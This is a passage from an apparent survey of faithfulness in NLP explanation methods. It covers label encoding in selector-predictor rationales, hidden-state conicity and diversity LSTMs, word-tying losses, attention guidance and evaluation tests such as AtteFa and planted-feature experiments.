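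Hsia and colleagues tried their two encoding schemes on Movies, where reviews average about 700 words. In the first scheme, an ordinary model predicts the label. The scheme then picks the words in the review that are most typical of that label, judged by how often each word appears in training reviews with that label compared with reviews with other labels. The predicted label is the only information about the model that affects this choice. The predictor can recover the label from these words every time, so the whole system matches the original model's accuracy of 92.5%.

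| Words selected | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues count a scheme as detected when the evaluator's accuracy is more than 10% below the system's own. EVAL-X therefore detected the scheme at one or five selected words but not at ten or more. The result for ten words is borderline because the evaluator's accuracy varied by several points across five training runs, but the results for 50 and 100 words are clear.

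The second scheme uses the evaluator itself to pick words. Anyone with a copy of the evaluator can search for a single word that makes it output the desired label. Without a copy, the researchers trained four imitations of the evaluator and picked words by a vote among them. These selections passed at 50 words or more.

Words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so EVAL-X correctly scores them as supporting that label. But it cannot detect that the selector chose them after the decision and left out any words that supported the opposite label. A 700-word review is likely to contain ten words that support a positive label and ten that support a negative one. EVAL-X can therefore detect a selection without evidence, such as a lone comma, but not a biased selection of real evidence.

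### Encoding as extra information in the choice

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, replace the examples with a general definition based on conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs it selected helps to predict the label even after we know what those inputs contain. If $r$ is the set of selected positions and $x_r$ their content, this means roughly that

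$$P(y \mid x_r,\ \text{the selector chose } r) \ne P(y \mid x_r)$$

Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that every review contains both periods and commas. A review that contains a period then has a 0.5 probability of being positive. If Hsia and colleagues' imaginary selector is always right, learning that it chose the period raises that probability to 1, so all the information about the label comes from the selector's choice.

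The definition also helps explain why Hsia and colleagues' typical words passed EVAL-X. Suppose 80% of reviews containing "wonderful" are positive. A selector that picks the word only after deciding on "positive" never picks it in reviews it judges negative, so nearly all the reviews where it picks the word will be positive. EVAL-X estimates the 80%, which looks respectable, and misses the extra information about the label that comes from the word having been selected. When the selector picks 50 or 100 words, the words alone almost determine the label, so the gap between the two percentages shrinks, although the selector still decides on the label first. The chest pain example also counts as encoding, because the choice of a heart scan reveals that the blood test was abnormal.

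Puli and colleagues also report finding encoding in explanations that a large language model generated. A model can therefore encode even when it is not part of a pair trained to communicate.

### What people take a highlight to mean

Zheng and colleagues trace such failures to a single cause, which is that nobody understands why the selector picks the words it does. They link these failures to two that Jacovi and Goldberg had named the Trojan explanation and the dominant selector. Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of social misalignment also applies, because people who see three highlighted words assume that the system searched the review for evidence and weighed what it found. If the selector had already determined the answer, the highlight misleads them, even though the predictor read only those words.

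Researchers disagree about the remedy. According to Zheng and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg favor systems that predict first and then select words. Readers who know this order can take the words as an argument for a decision already made. Zheng and colleagues want the selection to come first, with the selector as an "unbiased evidence collector" that gathers everything relevant and leaves the decision to the predictor. They add that nobody can verify that the selector and predictor divide the work this way without understanding the selector.

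To see how well people can understand a selector model, researchers trained two on film review sentences and replaced single words with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among the cases where the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed in 33.5% for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, which was also the more accurate, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

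By Ju and colleagues' argument about consistency tests, such changes do not make the explanations unfaithful, because the predictor did read different words when the selection changed. But the changes do make the selector hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues showed graduate students with machine learning knowledge ten of a model's real decisions, then asked them to match selections to the original and reworded sentences. The students were right in 45 of 80 cases, where guessing would give about 40. The study was small, but it gives no sign that the students had understood the selector.

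A reader can check whether a particular word is in a rationale, and if it isn't, the predictor did not read it. The internal vector that an image classifier passes to its last layer doesn't allow this check, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that a rationale no more deserves to be called an explanation than such a vector does.

### Does a design need a score?

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and they want the explanations of such models to be tested in the same way as any others. Their example is attention, which researchers had described as inherently interpretable because the weights are part of the model's calculation. The 2019 experiments then cast doubt on that claim.

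Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model's full reasoning, so it must leave information out. There are therefore more ways of reasoning than explanations, and some inputs must get an explanation that does not match the reasoning exactly. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for groups of similar inputs. This requires a clear idea of how well an explanation fits a model. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that this idea is well-defined, at least for causal explanations of neural networks.

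The opposing case is that an explanation needs no faithfulness score if the model's structure proves it faithful. Jain and colleagues say that they can be certain which words contributed to the predictor's output. That statement is true, even though it leaves out almost everything about how the predictor works. An explanation that omits information is incomplete, but it is false only if it claims to cover more than it does.

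The history of attention supports the same distinction. The weights do determine the average of the hidden states, and none of the experiments refuted that. The inference from hidden states to words failed, but the design had never guaranteed it. The corresponding mistake with a selector and predictor is to infer from "the predictor read only these words" that "these words are why the system chose this label".

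A design still needs to be checked for programming errors, which is different from running a faithfulness test. A programmer might accidentally pass hidden states to the predictor along with the words, or leave the original word positions visible. One can look for such errors by reading the code, or by giving the predictor the same selected words from two different texts and checking that the outputs are identical.

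### Which claims each can support

The table shows what a separate selector and predictor can guarantee, and what tests can add, if the system works as designed.

| Claim | From the design | From tests |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor read only the highlighted words | Certain for every text | Not needed |
| No other word affected the output | Only if the selector cannot see the other words | A single counterexample refutes it, but passes cannot prove it |
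| Removing the highlighted words would change the output | No, since the selector would pick others | Yes, for the texts tested |
| The highlighted words contain evidence for the label | No, since the selection may encode it | EVAL-X gives some evidence |
| The selector weighed the evidence fairly | No | Not from EVAL-X |
| Readers understand the decision better | No | Only from studies with people |

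*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that researchers rely heavily on computed scores and less often run user studies, the kind of study needed for the last row. It also reports that the evidence on whether explanations help users is mixed.

The difference between the first two claims matters in practice. Jain and colleagues want faithful explanations partly because, without them, nobody can know whether a model exploits gender. Suppose an employer screens job applications with a selector and a predictor, and the selector never selects the word "she". The employer can prove that the predictor did not read "she". But the selector may have read it and picked weaker qualifications as a result, so the employer cannot claim that the word had no effect. If the employer deleted gendered words before the selector ran, it could make that claim about those words, but others, such as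 the name of a women's college, could still reveal the applicant's gender.

If a model with ordinary attention was trained on a faithfulness test, only evaluation can show that its attention is faithful, because nothing in its design prevents the output from depending on words the attention doesn't highlight. Its test scores can still support claims about what happens when someone removes words or alters attention weights, which may be all a user needs. But because training directly rewarded high scores, any broader claim about how the model uses its attention needs evidence from measures that weren't part of the training.

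## Training on the suspected cause and checking with untrained measures

A faithfulness loss rewards a model for doing well on a test. Researchers can instead look for why attention fails the test, train the model against the suspected cause, and save the test for evaluation. They can also check any trained model with untrained measures, which are faithfulness tests that were not used in the training loss or to choose the final model.

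### Hidden states that are nearly alike

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) offers a simple explanation for the 2019 results. The attention layer averages hidden states, and if those states are nearly identical, their average stays nearly the same whatever the weights are. A recurrent encoder could produce such states by storing a summary of the whole text at every position. Shuffling the weights would then hardly change the output, and a heatmap could not show which words the model used.

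They measure the similarity of a text's hidden states with a number called conicity. It compares the direction of each state $h_i$ with that of $g$, the plain average of all $m$ states:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, g), \qquad g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so high conicity means that the states all lie in a narrow cone.

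The table shows three invented texts of three words each, and each hidden state has two numbers. The attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The last layer adds the two numbers in the weighted average and turns the sum into a probability.

| Hidden states | Conicity | Output | Output with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, 0), (3, −1) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
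| (5, −3), (1, 1), (−3, 5) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Reversing the weights barely matters for the similar states in the top row, but it changes the label for the more varied states in the middle row. Variety alone is not enough to make the weights matter. The states in the bottom row point in quite different directions, but the numbers in each add up to 2, so the output is 0.88 with any weights.

In ordinary LSTMs, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets, while vectors with random directions gave 0.02 to 0.30. The models also put a lot of attention on punctuation. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention, perhaps because the states at those positions held a summary of the text.

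### Making the states differ

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM changes the design of the encoder. After computing a state $\hat h_t$, it removes the part that points in the same direction as the sum $q_t$ of all earlier states:

$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top q_t}{q_t^\top q_t}\, q_t, \qquad q_t = \sum_{i<t} h_i$$

The diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary encoder and adds conicity to the loss:

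$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{conicity}$$

In most of their experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.5. The table gives accuracy in percent, with conicity in brackets. The last column is for a network that has attention but processes each word without context.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 81.8 (0.68) | 80.0 (0.20) | 80.1 (0.28) | 80.1 |
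| Film reviews (IMDb) | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.7 (0.18) | 88.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 (0.53) | 95.4 (0.06) | 96.0 (0.18) | 92.9 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 92.3 (0.61) | 92.0 (0.08) | 87.1 (0.12) | 85.4 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78.2 (0.56) | 77.0 (0.12) | 76.5 (0.27) | 75.4 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | 40.1 (0.48) | 40.2 (0.05) | 56.1 (0.21) | 33.2 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 63.1 (0.45) | 58.2 (0.06) | 54.3 (0.07) | 37.4 |

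Conicity fell sharply on every dataset, and accuracy mostly stayed within a few points. On the two sets of film reviews, however, both new models did about as well as the network without context. They may have become easier to explain partly by losing most of what the encoder added. This would fit Serrano and Smith's finding that attention does better in models without an encoder. That loss can't be the full explanation, because the diversity LSTM answered 100% of the simplest bAbI questions correctly, while the network without context answered only 42%.

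Mohankumar and colleagues then ran tests that were not part of the training loss. They removed hidden states in order of attention until the model's decision changed. On several datasets, the ordinary model kept its decision until a large share of the states had been removed, while the new models changed theirs much sooner. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the new models' outputs far more. The exceptions had little to do with similarity. In question answering, the ordinary model already changed its answer quickly because it attended to the answer word itself. In paraphrase detection, decisions changed late because the model needs most of the sentence.

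Other comparisons did not alter the attention weights. The correlation between attention and gradients was about 65% higher on average in the diversity LSTM than in the ordinary model, including a rise from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, although it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. Attention on punctuation in Yelp fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a selector like Lei and colleagues' to find a short set of words from which each model could still predict the label. On SST, the ordinary model gave these words 35% of its attention and the diversity LSTM gave them 62%, even though the diversity LSTM's selections were shorter.

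Annotators also compared both versions of the heatmaps for 200 texts from each of four datasets, and chose the diversity LSTM's heatmap as the better explanation in 62% to 99% of cases. This is evidence that the new heatmaps are more plausible, which is a side effect of the training, since the loss does not use human judgments.

### Tying each state to its word

Conicity doesn't depend on which hidden state belongs to which word, so it would stay the same if two positions swapped their hidden states. A model with low conicity could therefore store one word's content at another word's position, as model C does, and its heatmap would still mislead readers.

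Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, deal with this more directly. They point out that a classifier only has to get the label right, so training gives it no reason to keep each word's information in that word's own state. One of their remedies penalizes the distance between the state $h_t$ and $e_t$, the vector that represents the word before the encoder:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

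where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy adds a second task. It hides 15% of the words and trains the model to predict each one from the state at its position.

The table shows F1 scores in percent for ordinary models and the two remedies, and how much F1 changes when all weights are made equal and when they are shuffled.

| Dataset | Ordinary: F1 | Equal | Shuffled | Tying: F1 | Equal | Shuffled | Hidden words: F1 | Equal | Shuffled |
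|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 | 82.8 | −5.9 | −15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | −2.3 | −3.9 | 95.0 | −3.3 | −14.6 | 95.2 | −1.5 | −6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | −9.8 | −14.1 | 91.4 | −39.7 | −43.2 | 91.5 | −76.3 | −66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 | 87.5 | −22.8 | −26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | −21.6 | −22.4 | 91.3 | −31.4 | −27.6 | 89.7 | −35.0 | −37.7 |

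Both remedies made the models depend more on their attention weights in nearly every case and lowered F1 only slightly. However, the largest drops in F1 from altering the weights are hard to interpret. Replacing the tied model's weights with equal ones lowered its F1 on IMDb to about 31, while random guessing would give about 50. The model probably gave almost every review the same label. The altered average may have just pushed it toward that label, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much the model uses each word.

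Tutek and Šnajder also explain why the weights had mattered so little. The last layer is linear until it converts its result to a probability, so that result is a weighted average of what each state would produce if it had all the attention. If every state alone would lead to the same answer, the weights make no difference. In the ordinary model on AG News, a single state gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89. Tying lowered this to 0.62 because the states for neutral words no longer indicated the predicted label.

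Keeping information about each word in its state was not enough. The team also tried adding each word's vector to its state, which guarantees that the state contains this information. They estimate that this preserved more of it than tying did on four of five datasets. Yet they report that this method did about as well under altered weights as attaching the word's vector alongside the state. When the vector was attached, shuffling lowered F1 on SST by only 4.7 points, slightly less than in the ordinary model. The last layer could presumably still use the part of the state that summarizes the context.

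A preliminary experiment suggests that tying helps less in deeper encoders. Replacing the attention weights with equal ones lowered the tied model's F1 on IMDb by 56 points with one layer, 51 with two and 8 with three. The ordinary model's drop also shrank, from 10 points to about 1, and the results for other datasets and remedies were irregular. Tutek and Šnajder say that their methods improve faithfulness but are "by no means" foolproof.

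### Guiding a transformer towards salient words

In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) try to reduce the mixing of information in transformers such as BERT. Before training, they score every word with TextRank, an algorithm that finds keywords from the links between neighboring words and uses no information about the task. Their loss, SaLoss, penalizes differences between the last layer's attention and these scores. The loss therefore affects mixing in the lower layers only indirectly.

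The researchers removed words in order of importance until the label changed, using four attribution methods on five datasets. With SaLoss training, the label changed after fewer removals in 19 of the 20 combinations. When attention was the attribution method, the share of words removed fell from 40% to 19% on MultiRC but rose from 43% to 53% on AG News, the one exception.

An improvement for all four methods could mean that the model had become easier to explain, or that its predictions changed more readily when any part of the input was removed. Measuring the effect of random removal on each model would help to distinguish these explanations, but the main results include only one random-removal figure per dataset.

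The FRESH method provides better evidence because it trains a new classifier on the selected words, so the old model's fragility cannot inflate the scores. When the words were selected by attention, SaLoss raised the new classifier's F1 from 0.83 to 0.87 on SST and from 0.48 to 0.53 on a set of tweets. Training attention towards equal scores instead gave 0.82 and 0.43, so the improvement came from TextRank's choice of words. SaLoss made little difference on the other three datasets.

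### Whether this escapes Goodhart's law

The Goodhart argument still applies to training on a suspected cause, but less strongly. The conicity loss never runs the model with altered attention weights, so it does not directly reward the kind of reaction that lets model B pass. A model could also lower its conicity and still fail the permutation test, as one with the invented states whose numbers always add up to 2 would. Passing after such training is therefore informative in a way that it isn't for a model trained to pass.

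The test is still not fully independent of the training. If shuffling turns the weights $\alpha_i$ into $\alpha_i'$, the average changes by

$$\sum_i (\alpha_i' - \alpha_i)\, h_i$$

This is zero when all the states are identical and usually grows as they spread out, so the conicity loss acts on the quantity that determines the result. Mohankumar and colleagues found their suspected cause by asking why shuffling changes so little, so it is not very surprising that removing that cause helped.

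Goodhart's law also applies to the new target. A conicity of 0.05 might be a good sign in an ordinary model, but in a model trained for low conicity it mainly shows that the training worked.

Selection also favors lucky results, but the effect is modest. Mohankumar and colleagues chose their models by accuracy on validation data, so the faithfulness tests played no part in that step. Tutek and Šnajder, however, report only the best-performing of several values of $\delta$, and Chrysostomou and Aletras kept TextRank because two other ways of scoring words did slightly worse in early experiments. Researchers are also less likely to publish a method that leaves the scores unchanged. If four methods differed only by chance, the best would on average score about one standard deviation above their true mean. By comparison, gradient descent on a faithfulness loss adjusts millions of parameters over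 thousands of steps to raise the score.

### Attribution methods that the training did not guide

One way to check a trained heatmap is to see whether other attribution methods show the same change in the model. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) applies this check to models trained to highlight the words that people consider important. This training targets plausibility rather than faithfulness, but it is meant to make the model rely on those words, and it is similarly unclear whether it does.

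Researchers trained a transformer on film review sentences with a loss that penalized differences between one attribution method's scores and human annotations. Some runs used top-layer attention as that method, and others used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. The researchers then scored the models with methods not used in training, including ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the layers.

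The table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the annotations. A score of 100 means every annotated word ranked above every unannotated word, and 50 is chance. The two losses compete in ordinary guided training, whereas in the strict version the model has to bring the explanation loss close to its minimum.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on test sentences |
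|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 |
| Top-layer attention guided, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 |
| Rollout guided, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 |

Guiding top-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with people, but almost none of the gain carried over to the other methods. ALTI's agreement rose a little, probably because ALTI also includes the top layer. Ferreira and colleagues examined attention layer by layer and found the improvement almost entirely at the top. The model had apparently learned to attend to the right words there while doing its main computation in the layers below.

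Using some attribution methods to evaluate another is the second of Ju and colleagues' logic traps, and all the methods used for evaluation here could have missed a real change. The strict training on rollout makes that less likely, because it raised every method's score, so the methods could detect a change when the training affected the whole model. But it also lowered F1 by about three points, and a similar strict version for input times gradient lowered F1 on longer film reviews from 91.0 to 75.8. Making the model rely on the annotated words seems to lower F1, a loss the model avoided when guidance reached only the top layer.

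Ordinary guidance of top-layer attention raised average F1 on those longer reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer training runs turned out badly. The unguided methods showed no sign that the model was now using better evidence, so accuracy alone would have given the wrong impression.

The same check would suit a model trained on comprehensiveness. None of these methods removes words, so a learned reaction to gaps would not directly affect their scores. The check would compare the trained heatmap with the other methods before and after training, and it would need no human annotations. Ferreira and colleagues used one transformer and only sentiment tasks, and the two most detailed methods were too slow for the longer reviews.

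### Whether a highlighted word supports the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap cannot show whether a word supports the output or counts against it. Suppose a model gives a negative label to a restaurant review that calls the service "good". A high weight on "good" would look like a reason for the label, even though removing the word would make the model more confident in that label.

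Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, count how often this happens. They remove the word or image region with the largest absolute score. A violation occurs if the score is positive and the model's confidence in its label rises, or if the score is negative and the confidence falls. Attention scores are never negative, so a violation for attention is always a rise in confidence. They average the results over three kinds of removal: deleting the word, replacing it with a mask symbol and setting its attention weight to zero.

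The table shows the percentage of violations for attention weights alone and for weights multiplied by the gradient, which here measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each weight. The researchers also tried using only the gradient's sign or only its size.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention times the gradient's sign | 16 | 18 | 27 |
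| Attention times the gradient's size | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention times the gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be able to show the direction of an influence. The results only partly support this. The size of the gradient contains no information about direction, yet it reduced violations at least as much as the sign did. Much of the improvement must therefore come from picking a more influential word.

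Other tests largely failed to detect the problem. In two models that answer questions about images, attention had a violation rate of about 40% but did at least as well on sufficiency as attention times the gradient. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing many words in a test hides a mistake about the top word.

Whether a violation is a fault depends on what the heatmap is meant to show. A reader who takes a high weight to mean only that the word mattered, in either direction, is not misled when the word counts against the label.

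A model trained on a faithfulness loss may already have been trained on what the test measures. Xie and colleagues' comprehensiveness loss rewards a drop in confidence when the top words are removed, and that drop also prevents violations. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper would score nearly perfectly by setting the confidence to zero. Moradi and colleagues' loss overlaps with the version of the test that sets a weight to zero, but not with the versions that delete or mask a word, so only those two would provide new evidence about their model.

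### Looking for different weights with the same predictions

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turn Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with a second model into a score called AtteFa. They train an adversary with the same architecture as the original to give the same predictions with attention weights that are as different as possible. Then they compute

$$\text{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\; 1\right)$$

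TVD is half the difference between the two models' probabilities. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of attention weights are identical and about 0.693 when they do not overlap. For a recurrent model of film reviews, the adversary reached an average TVD of 0.038 and a JSD of 0.691. The score is therefore about 0.076/0.997 = 0.08, so almost completely different weights gave almost the same predictions.

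| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Each word processed on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial texts with one informative word | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| AG News | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The low scores for recurrent encoders fit the explanation that these encoders can move information between positions. In the artificial texts every other word was "something", and the recurrent adversary still attended elsewhere. For encoders that cannot move information this way, the score depended on how many words were informative. It was close to zero when at least three quarters were informative, because attention could then move to other useful words.

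The scores vary more between runs than the table suggests. In artificial texts where a quarter of the words were informative, nine runs of the model without context averaged 0.27, but five scored between 0.47 and 0.50 and the other four scored below 0.005. In the high-scoring runs, the adversary had changed its attention weights but largely failed to preserve the predictions, so the score depends on which of those two goals training happened to favor. The method also covers only tasks with two labels and models with a single set of attention weights.

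A deeper problem here is that AtteFa uses only the original model's predictions and weights for ordinary texts. Models A, B and C agree on both, so they would get the same score. An advantage is that a learned reaction to altered weights or missing words can't raise the score. But the score also can't show whether a faithfulness loss has changed how the model reaches its output, because it measures how easily another model could do the same job with different weights.

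### Planted features

All of these measures lack a known correct answer. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) create one by changing the data. Zhou and Shah later used this approach to check their search for high-scoring explanations.

In the text experiments, they took 12,000 beer reviews and gave them random labels. They then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in the reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. A model that ignores the articles can be right only about half the time. Their recurrent model with attention was right over 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles.

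Nearly all of the attention should therefore have been on the articles, but they received 8.6% of it and made up 7.9% of the words. After ten more training runs, the articles' average share of attention across all 11 runs was 10.3%.

In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label, and those in the second half were uninformative. One model put almost all its attention on the informative articles, but this was an accident of that run. Over 11 runs, these articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When the informative articles were in the second half instead, they received 12.0%, about as much as the uninformative ones.

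The task was possible for an explanation. In the simpler version, models with a selector and a separate predictor picked nearly as many articles as the number of selected words allowed, with one exception. In the harder version, they picked almost nothing but articles, including some uninformative ones that the predictor did not need.

This does not show that the output was independent of the attention weights. The encoder may have copied the information from "the" into the states of neighboring words, and attention may have relied on those states. A heatmap over words is still misleading in that case. Tests with planted features can expose models like B and C without altering any weights or removing any words, so it is hard for a model to pass them by reacting to the test.

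Their main limitation is that they require a new model trained on artificial data. Articles are a short, simple signal, so attention that finds them might still fail on a review whose sentiment depends on several phrases. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use the procedure to test an attribution method on a model with known behavior before using it on the real one.

Zhou and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Amini and Kosseim all tested models trained without a faithfulness loss. A direct check of whether such a loss improves the explanation would be to train the model of the altered beer reviews with Moradi and colleagues' loss, adapted to classification. If the model's pass rates rose but the share of attention on the articles, which determine the label, stayed near 10%, the training would have made the output depend on the attention weights without making the heatmap highlight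 the right words. If that share rose towards 100% over several runs, that would be strong evidence that the loss can improve the explanation.
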